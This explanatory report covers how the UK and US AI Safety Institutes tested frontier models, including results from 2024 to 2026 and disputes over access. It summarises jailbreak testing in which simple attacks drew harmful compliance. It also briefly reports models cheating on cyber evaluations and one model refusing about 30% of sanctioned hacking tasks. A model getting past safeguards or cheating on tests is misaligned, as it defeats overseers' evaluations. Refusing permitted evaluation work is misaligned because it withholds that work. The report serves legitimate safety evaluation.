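# What government AI safety institutes have published about frontier models

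## The institutes and how they test models

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI and US AISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They measure how much a model could help someone plan a cyber-attack or work with dangerous pathogens, how well it can carry out long tasks on its own, and how easily users can get past its developer's safeguards. They often test a model before its public release, and since 2024 they have published some of their findings. Both institutes date from November 2023 and changed their names in 2025.

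### Bletchley and the access agreements

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists them all. China had signed the summit's general declaration but is not on this list.

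Britain launched its institute at the same session. In June 2023 the responsible department employed only one AI researcher, as the institute's chair recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model before its release. The American institute came out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in the week of the summit. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that usually works on measurement and technical standards.

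Neither institute had power over the companies, so both relied on agreements. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare systems safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. On 1 April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum on working together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes agreed to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, look into exchanging staff, and share information as far as national law and their contracts allowed. On 29 August 2024 US AISI added agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave US AISI access to each company's major new models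 before and after release, and it planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements with the companies as not legally binding.

When these agreements were made, neither institute could demand access to a model or block its release. They could report their findings to the developer and their own governments. A company could decline further tests if it disliked how one went.

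### One test from start to finish

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how staff prepare before a model arrives. They design the experiments, then write and approve a draft of the report, including the kind of headline statements they expect to make. They call this preregistration, and its main purpose is to save time, since a release may be only days or weeks away. Each company and each test gets a code name, and only people on a named list know the details.

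The developer then gives the institute access to a version of the model, usually through the same kind of programming interface that customers use. This version may differ from the one later released to the public. UK AISI would also like a version without trained refusals, the option to switch off safeguards, the ability to train the model further on particular tasks, and conversations with the engineers who know it best. It often can't train the model further.

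US AISI and UK AISI describe the next steps in testing in their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set", a batch of practice tasks. They read the results by hand to find failures caused by the set-up rather than the model, and fixed the prompts and tools. Then they ran the full set. The practice tasks have to be separate from the scored ones, because tuning prompts on the scored tasks will inflate the result.

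UK AISI still missed some faults. After the full cyber run, it found that a change in its own infrastructure had made the model's Python tool time out. In other cases, the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff reviewed those answers and counted them as correct.

The depth of a test depends on the time available and on what testers find. In 2024, UK AISI described three tiers of testing as an ideal it was still working towards. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff add manual attacks and some expert probing, which take another week or two. The most intensive tier, with full expert probing and sometimes studies on human volunteers, takes several weeks.

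Both institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publishing findings is a separate decision. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI said it would publish only "a select portion" of its results and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer at the time, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and could not release everything because results often contain sensitive material. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30, and it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has since become more open. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts, includes separate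 evaluations from spring 2026 of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it a set of questions. UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them too. These people scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute uses their scores as a human baseline for models' results. A second language model marks the answers using a rubric that experts wrote, and UK AISI calibrates its marking against marks from human experts.

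Comparing models with human baselines requires care. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on practical biology. The human test-takers could decline to answer, but US AISI made the models answer every question. To keep the comparison fair, it credited the humans with the chance of guessing correctly on each question they had skipped. Even when a model clearly outscores people with doctorates, the result only shows that it is better at answering the questions. US AISI wrote that once a model matches experts on such a test, other methods are needed to determine whether it helps anyone succeed in a laboratory.

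Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model takes actions. A program called the scaffold sends the model a text containing the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command inside an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model solves the task or runs out of budget.

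Most of the institutes' cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a target system, find a hidden "flag", usually a random string of text, and report it. A computer can score this without any judgement. For the 2024 test, UK AISI took 15 tasks from a public competition and had experts write 32 private ones. The public tasks come with data on how human competitors did, and the private ones are less likely to be in a model's training data.

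UK AISI grades these tasks by the skill a human would need:

- A *technical non-expert* knows little or nothing about security but has some technical background, like a software engineer.
- An *apprentice* has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.
- A *practitioner* has three to ten years.
- An *expert* is a veteran with at least ten years and deep knowledge of several areas.

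The full 2024 scale ran from zero to six, with the top two levels for nation states, but no task in that test went above expert. Reviewers grade each task separately for every area of skill it involves. They graded breaking out of a "chroot jail", a restricted part of a file system, as apprentice level for exploiting the weakness and non-expert level for networking. The grades are expert opinion, and UK AISI warned that the tasks may not resemble the daily work of people at those levels. A model that solves an apprentice-level task could therefore still be unable to do a junior employee's job.

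A single puzzle also doesn't test whether a model can string steps together, which is the hard part of many attacks. The institute tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must find its way from one machine to the next over a long series of actions. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

A hacker might well work alongside a model, so UK AISI's specialists also test models by hand. If a model fails a task alone, they may describe the vulnerability to it and see whether it can do the rest. Or they may follow the run step by step, editing or approving each action and redirecting the model when it gets stuck. This shows how much help the model needs, which they can't learn from the failure alone.

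To test a model's safeguards, institute staff try to make it answer requests that it should refuse, using published attacks or new ones. They record how often the model complies and how many hours of expert work the attack took. An attack that works across many kinds of harmful request is called a universal jailbreak. Compliance alone is a weak guide to danger, since a model may comply but give wrong instructions.

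The most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, which Ilott and Leung compare to randomised controlled trials. One group attempts a task with an AI model and another with ordinary tools such as internet search. The uplift is the difference in their performance. In one such study, UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone (an invented figure), their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would raise the success rate to about 54%, so 2.7 times as many people would succeed, not 4.7 times. The study also assessed only written plans. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and the organisers need tasks that resemble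 the dangerous ones without being dangerous, so the institutes run few of them.

### Pass@N and the standard error

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI mostly scored the results with Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks ten times each. It solves two tasks every time, one task four times, three tasks twice each, and the last four never. That makes 30 successes in 100 attempts, so its average chance of success on a single try, Pass@1, is 30%. But it solves six of the ten tasks at least once, so its Pass@10 is 60%.

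Pass@10 makes sense when the user can easily tell success from failure. Someone trying to break into a server knows when they are in and can keep trying until it works. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may not be discovered until much later, so the single-attempt success rate is more realistic in that case. UK AISI uses both measures, so readers have to check which one they are looking at. Pass@N is its main statistic in pre-deployment tests, while the Trends Report gives the average success rate over ten attempts.

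The results also carry a standard error, which indicates how far an average might move if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind. They take the score on each task, compute the standard deviation *s* of those scores, and divide by the square root of the number of tasks:

SE = *s* / √*n*

In the invented example, the ten single-try scores have a standard deviation of about 0.39. Dividing that by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 12 percentage points for the Pass@1 result of 30%. For Pass@10, each task scores either one or zero, so the standard deviation rises to 0.52 and the result is 60% with a standard error of 16 points. Another model at 70% would have solved only one more task, which is little evidence that it is better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

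### Why a weak scaffold hides ability

The standard error does not cover mistakes in the set-up, which mostly make a model look less capable than it is. A language model by itself only produces text, so it depends on the scaffold to act. If the scaffold provides a tool that is hard to use, omits an address or ends the run too early, the model fails at something it could have done. Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

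In UK AISI's own trials, two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's scaffold, using separate practice tasks, also raised the model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the older one needed.

Models sometimes don't attempt the task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a staff review of the logs from 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, mostly by typing an apology into the tool meant for submitting flags, which it called some 60,000 times. Its score alone would have suggested that it was bad at hacking, but the team concluded that they couldn't tell whether it could solve the tasks it had refused.

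Token limits also affect results, and more than they used to. No attempt in that study ran past 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) let models run much longer and found that they solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with limits of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of human work to 14 hours. Older models gained less from longer runs, and UK AISI wrote in March 2026 that larger token budgets had rarely changed results until about November 2025. The token limits of 2024 therefore probably hid less of models' capability than the same limits would now, though the weaker scaffolds of that time remain a problem.

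A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score is usually better evidence that the model has the ability, but a model can also get the flag in a cyber task by cheating, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Comparisons between models need the most caution. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes had tuned their scaffolds mainly for Anthropic's models, so some of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's models may have come from the tuning.

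## May 2024: the UK's results for five unnamed models

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. The interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety had come out a few days earlier. The post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), covers five language models that "major labs" had already released. UK AISI called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and didn't name the developers. Staff ran the tests in April, according to the progress report UK AISI published the same day as the results.

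In February 2024, UK AISI had reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and that basic prompting immediately broke one model's safeguards. Those results came from demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, and the institute did not consider the demonstrations robust evaluations. The May update was its first attempt to present its test designs and results together.

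### Chemistry and biology

All five models answered questions from a private set of more than 600 written by experts. The set covered basic textbook biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and "automating biology", which deals with laboratory robots and outsourced lab work. Some questions imitated a novice and contained a misconception that the model had to identify to answer correctly. Others imitated an expert and used specialist jargon. The models answered in free text, and staff averaged each model's results over five runs.

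The human baseline came from a small group of experts with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Two experts answered each question in basic biology, and three answered each question in chemistry and automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered a subset of the questions.

Most models did about as well as these experts. Green did slightly worse (p < 0.05, so chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 20). Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts did (p < 0.001). Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for research ideas. For example, it suggested specific versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Models sometimes made up function names when writing code for lab robots.

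UK AISI checked its automatic marker against human markers, and it accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that humans had marked as incorrect. The marker was less reliable on partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the automatic marker and humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. Yellow's weakness was in this partly correct category, so the marking may explain part of its gap to the experts.

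### Hacking and software tasks

For the cyber tests, UK AISI took 83 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 12 from CSAW, a competition for university students. It also had experts write ten private tasks. Each model had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded (Pass@3).

The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file, which means working out what a program does without its source code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest area overall.

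The models did about as well on the private tasks, and UK AISI concluded that solutions leaked into their training data were unlikely to explain the results. But ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If a model had solved five of them, for example, the standard error of its success rate would be about 17 percentage points.

The agent tests mainly used software tasks, which staff sorted by how long an expert engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web app, could take more than four hours, up to a maximum of 20. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. The limit for each run was 300,000 tokens on a short task and 10 million on a long one.

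UK AISI also tested its own scaffold on the GAIA benchmark, to check that poor tools weren't limiting the models' performance. The scaffold scored 25%, compared with 24% for a rival and 32% for the leader. Its tools were therefore close to the best of the time, though a better scaffold might still have raised the models' scores somewhat.

Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. The post is inconsistent about whether Green attempted the long tasks, and its text gives no agent results for Red or Yellow. UK AISI's summary that "no current models" could handle long tasks is therefore based on two models, or three if Green attempted them.

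Staff also read the failed attempts. On short tasks the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors. On long tasks they produced good initial plans, but then didn't test their solutions enough or didn't correct early mistakes. Sometimes they treated a subtask as finished when it wasn't.

These scores are now out of date. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

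### Jailbreaks

The safeguards results cover every model except Yellow. Staff used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a private set of requests for dangerous information that hardly anyone would legitimately need. They made the requests first without a jailbreak, then with a different jailbreak for each model, developed in-house.

The attacks were basic. Some inserted the question into a fixed template, and others used a few automated steps to write a prompt for each question. All used the standard programming interface, so they needed no special access. Staff tuned each attack on a small set of questions and measured its success on others.

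Without an attack, most models complied with relatively few requests, but Green complied with up to 28% of those in the private set. With an attack, all four models complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts, in both the public and private sets.

Counting only the most compliant of five answers can greatly raise the measured compliance rate. If a model complied on 60% of single attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would comply at least once in five attempts on about 99% of questions (1 − 0.4⁵). The result is good evidence that a persistent user could get an answer, but a single attempt may have failed fairly often. It also can't be used to rank the four models' safeguards, since each model faced a different attack.

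UK AISI also checked whether the attacks made the answers worse. The harmful question sets had no reference answers, so staff applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in correctness. This is indirect evidence that the harmful answers were also of normal quality.

### What the colour labels revealed and concealed

The labels let readers combine results from different tests into a rough profile of each model. The table gives the results that UK AISI stated by colour. UK AISI did not give the cyber scores by colour in the text.

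| Model | Science questions, compared with experts | Short agent tasks completed | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar | Not stated | Complied with almost all under attack |
| Purple | Similar, better on some biology | 20–40% | Complied with almost all under attack |
| Green | Marginally weaker | Under 10% | Up to 28% without an attack, almost all under attack |
| Blue | Similar | 20–40% | Complied with almost all under attack |
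| Yellow | More partial answers | Not stated | Not stated |

Simple attacks worked on every model tested against them, and the leading models could not yet do half a day's software work alone. Green was weak at science and agent tasks, yet it was the most likely to answer harmful questions.

Because the models were unnamed, outsiders couldn't ask Green's developer to explain the 28%, and customers couldn't choose to avoid the model. Anyone could run the picoCTF tasks or the HarmBench requests on a public model, but they couldn't check UK AISI's scores without knowing which colour to compare it with. If UK AISI later tested Green's successor, readers couldn't tell whether its safeguards had improved. UK AISI did send each developer detailed findings on its own model. The institute again left models unlabelled in some charts of its 2025 Trends Report.

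UK AISI said it had anonymised the models but gave no reason. The closest official explanation came from Parliament a month earlier. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), the MP Greg Clark asked whether the institute had received access to models that developers were about to release. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, declined to say which models it was testing because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". Commercial sensitivity could plausibly justify withholding the name of an unreleased model, but the five models in the May update were already on the market.

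The institute's February 2024 policy also restricted publishing proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. This is a better explanation for keeping the biology questions private than for not naming the models.

A likelier reason, though only an inference, is that UK AISI depended on the companies' goodwill. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Billy Perrigo reports that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies cooperative than to antagonise them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine that the institute wanted to preserve these relationships and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. He was not talking about the colour labels, but naming a company whose safeguards had just failed would have put its relationship with the institute at risk.

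### Press and researchers

Headlines focused on the jailbreaks, and Holyrood's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* is typical. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the models as four of the "most used" chatbots, though UK AISI had not said this.

The institute declined to identify the models or companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that nobody knew whether the institute had tested the latest versions, and quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that the tests included OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was almost certainly right, because the companies announced them in mid-May, after the tests.

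Three days before the update, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that tests of this kind can't establish whether AI products are safe, because developers can train a model on the test questions, small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour, and safety depends on how people use the product. The point about changes applies directly to the colour-coded results, since readers didn't know which versions UK AISI had tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the government to have the power to demand access to models and block their release, arguing that testing would mean little without it.

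### The dispute over pre-release access

All five models were already public, and many people doubted that UK AISI was getting access to new models before their release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that as an American company it should only have to follow American rules. Sources at other companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

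Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on how specific their commitments were. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, the government and the companies had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request. The statement from Bletchley that November was also general.

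Commenters on the newsletter argued over this, and some doubted that any specific commitment existed. One detailed reply concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit without breaking any specific written commitment. This seems the fairest reading, since the companies' quoted responses did not deny that they had agreed to something.

UK AISI responded briefly in its progress report, where it wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and repeated that it had tested one frontier model before release, without naming it. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which would fit Politico's account that only Google DeepMind had given access. Three people told TIME in 2025 that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

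On 28 May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) said the reported access problems would be "a major concern" if accurate. The committee, which Clark chaired, asked the government to list the models that UK AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings and state whether developers had made changes as a result. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access, as Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported. The magazine asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, but received no reply.

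In June 2024 Anthropic announced that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's model card that UK AISI had received only shallow access. Anthropic had described techniques for getting around refusals as internal research, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post warned that testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later discover with more time and better techniques.

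## November 2024: the joint test of upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint report on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model it covers, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike UK AISI's update in May, the report names every model. The full results are in a technical report of nearly 50 pages, and a selection is in a blog post, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* had already mentioned the test in October.

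The two institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the results, so "joint" slightly overstates the collaboration. MLex, a regulatory news service, put the word in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). UK AISI had already tested the original version of the model and shared those results with US AISI, according to a passage from Anthropic's model card quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

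The institutes compared the upgraded model with three reference models: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Only US AISI used o1-preview, and only in its biology and hacking tests. When UK AISI wrote of "the best reference model", it meant the better of the June Claude and GPT-4o.

The institutes tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two Claude models. They wanted to be sure of noticing if the upgraded Claude was far ahead of rival models at something dangerous, so they preferred to err in its favour. Every model had the same number of attempts and messages, whatever it cost to run. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human's time would have cost, and they warned that a bigger budget might have raised the scores.

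### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, the public multiple-choice test of practical biology, with 1,166 questions in all. The scores appear only in charts, but US AISI described how the upgraded Claude compared with human experts:

| Question set | Questions | What it tests | Upgraded Claude against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 33 | Planning long procedures for copying and combining DNA | Significantly weaker |
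| Protocols | 108 | Finding faults in laboratory instructions | Significantly weaker |
| Figures | 181 | Reading figures in research papers | Significantly weaker |
| Tables | 244 | Reading tables in research papers | Similar |
| Sequences | 600 | Interpreting and changing DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better |

Because the human experts could use software for the cloning and sequence questions, US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with free packages for computational biology. It also ran the same questions without these tools to see how much difference they made.

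Tools made a large difference on the sequence questions. The upgraded Claude and o1-preview both improved significantly with them. Without tools, the upgraded Claude scored below the experts on every question set except tables. This makes sense because much of the work with sequences is computation, which a short program does more reliably than a language model reading the letters. Real users can install the same packages, so the score with tools is more realistic.

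US AISI found no clear effect on cloning, but the test had only 33 questions. A score of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

In another run, US AISI let the models decline to answer, as the humans could. The models generally answered fewer questions than the humans and were still less accurate on the ones they answered. In many of these cases, the humans had tools and the models did not.

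These scores are only a rough guide to what the models can do. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong options, so US AISI recommended open-ended questions for future tests. *LABBench2* (2026), a later version of the benchmark, has open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, and models' accuracy on it was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. The new tasks are harder in other ways, so the format can't explain the whole drop. US AISI didn't test knowledge of biological weapons, and it expected that the models would have scored higher with web search and access to the scientific literature.

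UK AISI also tested the model's biological capabilities, but wrote that it was not publishing those findings "at this time" and gave no reason. In May it had published biology and chemistry results for five models without naming them, whereas the model in the November test was named. UK AISI already had a private set of open-ended questions, the format US AISI was recommending, so its findings would probably have been more informative than those that were published.

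### Hacking

The table below gives the results for hacking, software and reasoning. The figures not marked Pass@10 are averages over attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | June Claude | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hacking, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | Not tested | 52% |
| UK hacking, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | Not tested | 0% |
| US hacking, Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
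| US hacking, Cybench (single attempt) | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 19.0% |
| US machine-learning engineering | 57% | 46% | Not tested | 23% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | Not tested | 48% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | Not tested | 0% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 29% | Not tested | 35% |

UK AISI's 47 capture-the-flag tasks came with little explanation. A typical prompt gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked the model to find it. The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the 29 tasks at technical non-expert level, against 82% for the June version. At apprentice level it solved 36% of 14 tasks, against 29%. That difference is one task, and the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so it is little evidence of progress. No model solved any of the three tasks rated practitioner level or above.

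The improvement was clearer on the 17 non-expert tasks that involved exploiting a weakness in a system. The upgraded model solved 82% of them and the June version 59%, a difference of four tasks. The upgraded model was weaker at longer work, failing all eight tasks that required at least apprentice-level skill in planning or carrying out an attack, though UK AISI hadn't designed the suite to test this thoroughly and drew no strong conclusion. The suite also left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure.

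Scores were slightly lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. This could mean the model had seen some public solutions in training, but the two groups were small and contained different kinds of task. UK AISI thought the comparison gave some evidence that leaked solutions didn't explain its broader findings.

US AISI used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. *Cybench* gives the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

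The upgraded Claude solved 13 tasks (32.5%) and the best reference models solved 14 (35%). This difference means little, because the June Claude and o1-preview solved the same 13 tasks and each solved one more in only one of ten attempts. The upgraded Claude's average success rate on a single attempt was slightly higher, again by much less than the standard error.

All the models did better on tasks that humans had solved quickly. None solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

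The US results also show how much depends on the set-up. A few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that without step-by-step guidance, neither the June Claude nor o1-preview could solve a task that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes. In US AISI's test, the same models solved tasks of up to 75 minutes. US AISI used a different scaffold and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. It also allowed ten attempts at each task, but this can't be the full explanation, because the June Claude solved one 20-minute task in seven of its ten attempts.

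Raising the 100-message limit would probably not have improved the upgraded Claude's success rate much, since cutting the limit to 50 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

Both institutes' tests were hard for the models of 2024 but have since become easy. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench tasks the company ran, in all ten attempts at each, and that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's current suite of narrow cyber tasks, which take people up to 12 hours.

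### What human hints added

After the automated runs, UK AISI's specialists went back to three tasks that the upgraded Claude had failed and tried to help it complete them.

The first, "My Place", required the model to exploit three vulnerabilities to take control of a system. Reviewers had rated the task between practitioner and expert level. The model consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities. The third, which was cryptographic, was the core of the task, and the model showed no sign of being able to exploit it even with further hints.

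The second was an apprentice-level task on a website. The model sometimes suggested the correct vulnerability but had no workable plan for exploiting it. It couldn't write a working attack even after the specialists gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code.

The third task, also apprentice-level, required the model to redirect victims to an address the attacker chose. The model found every device on the network and produced a correct plan once it understood the task, but it couldn't carry out the plan even with an operator's help.

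In all three cases the model was better at finding weaknesses or planning than at making an attack work. This suggests that a novice working with the model would have got stuck at the same point, while a skilled attacker might have saved some time on the early steps. UK AISI didn't measure either effect, and three tasks is a very small sample. But the probing does make it less likely that the sparse prompts alone caused the failures.

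### Software and AI development

The institutes test software skills partly because a model that can't do something harmful itself might help to build another model that can. US AISI used nine of the 13 machine-learning tasks in *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), dropping four that had little or no starter code. In one task, the agent has to train a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs, and in another it has to make a language model run faster.

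The score measures the agent's result on a scale from a simple starting solution (0%) to the best human result (100%). If the starting program classifies 50% of images correctly and the best human entry classifies 90%, an agent that reaches 70% is halfway between them and scores 50%. For tasks with no public leaderboard, US AISI used the highest possible result as 100%.

The upgraded Claude averaged 57% over five attempts per task. The blog post and the technical report's summary give 48% for the best reference model, but the detailed results give 46% for the June Claude. The institutes didn't explain the discrepancy. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June version. The upgraded model had the highest average on six of the nine tasks, but it scored 10% on the task of speeding up a language model, compared with 47% for the June version.

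UK AISI's tests covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. The upgraded Claude succeeded on the software engineering tasks 66% of the time, and the June version 64%. The longest of these tasks, which takes an expert about an hour, was to build a fake Anthropic API that steals users' access keys. The upgraded model succeeded in 20% of attempts and the June version in 50%.

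The lead in general reasoning is larger, at 47% against 35% for GPT-4o, but much of it comes from one of the six equally weighted groups of tasks that UK AISI averaged. In that group, the model had to work out how profitable various activities were, and the upgraded Claude scored 87% against GPT-4o's 37%. Without that group, the lead shrinks from 12 percentage points to about five.

The upgraded Claude still mostly failed at machine learning tasks. It succeeded in 10% of its attempts to debug a faulty training run and never removed the duplicates from a large dataset efficiently. On the second task, staff saw it try a wider variety of solutions than the reference models did. It tended to go straight to a solution that might work, without first testing its program on a small part of the data. UK AISI had seen the same lack of testing in the models it studied in May.

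The UK institute disclosed further problems with its figures. Staff ran some tasks fewer times than planned, and some technical faults may have been recorded as failures by the model.

### Safeguards

Both institutes sent the model harmful requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. UK AISI did not tune its attacks for the upgraded Claude, and US AISI changed its attacks little or not at all, so the results show what someone could do with existing methods.

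UK AISI used a language model to judge whether each response complied with the request. It measured how often a single attempt got a compliant answer, and how often at least one of five attempts at the same request did. Staff checked samples of the responses marked as compliant and agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time. These scores don't measure whether the answers were correct.

The main attack was one that UK AISI had developed against the June version. On harmful requests from the public HarmBench set, the upgraded Claude complied in 77.8% of single attempts, and it complied at least once in five attempts for 97.8% of requests. The institute also used a private set of requests for help with crimes, written in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on which the rates were 71.8% and 85.3%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success,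 at least one of five attempts would have worked on nearly all of these private requests, so the model must have refused some of them consistently.

The attack had little effect on the quality of the model's work. The model's accuracy on difficult but harmless science questions was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

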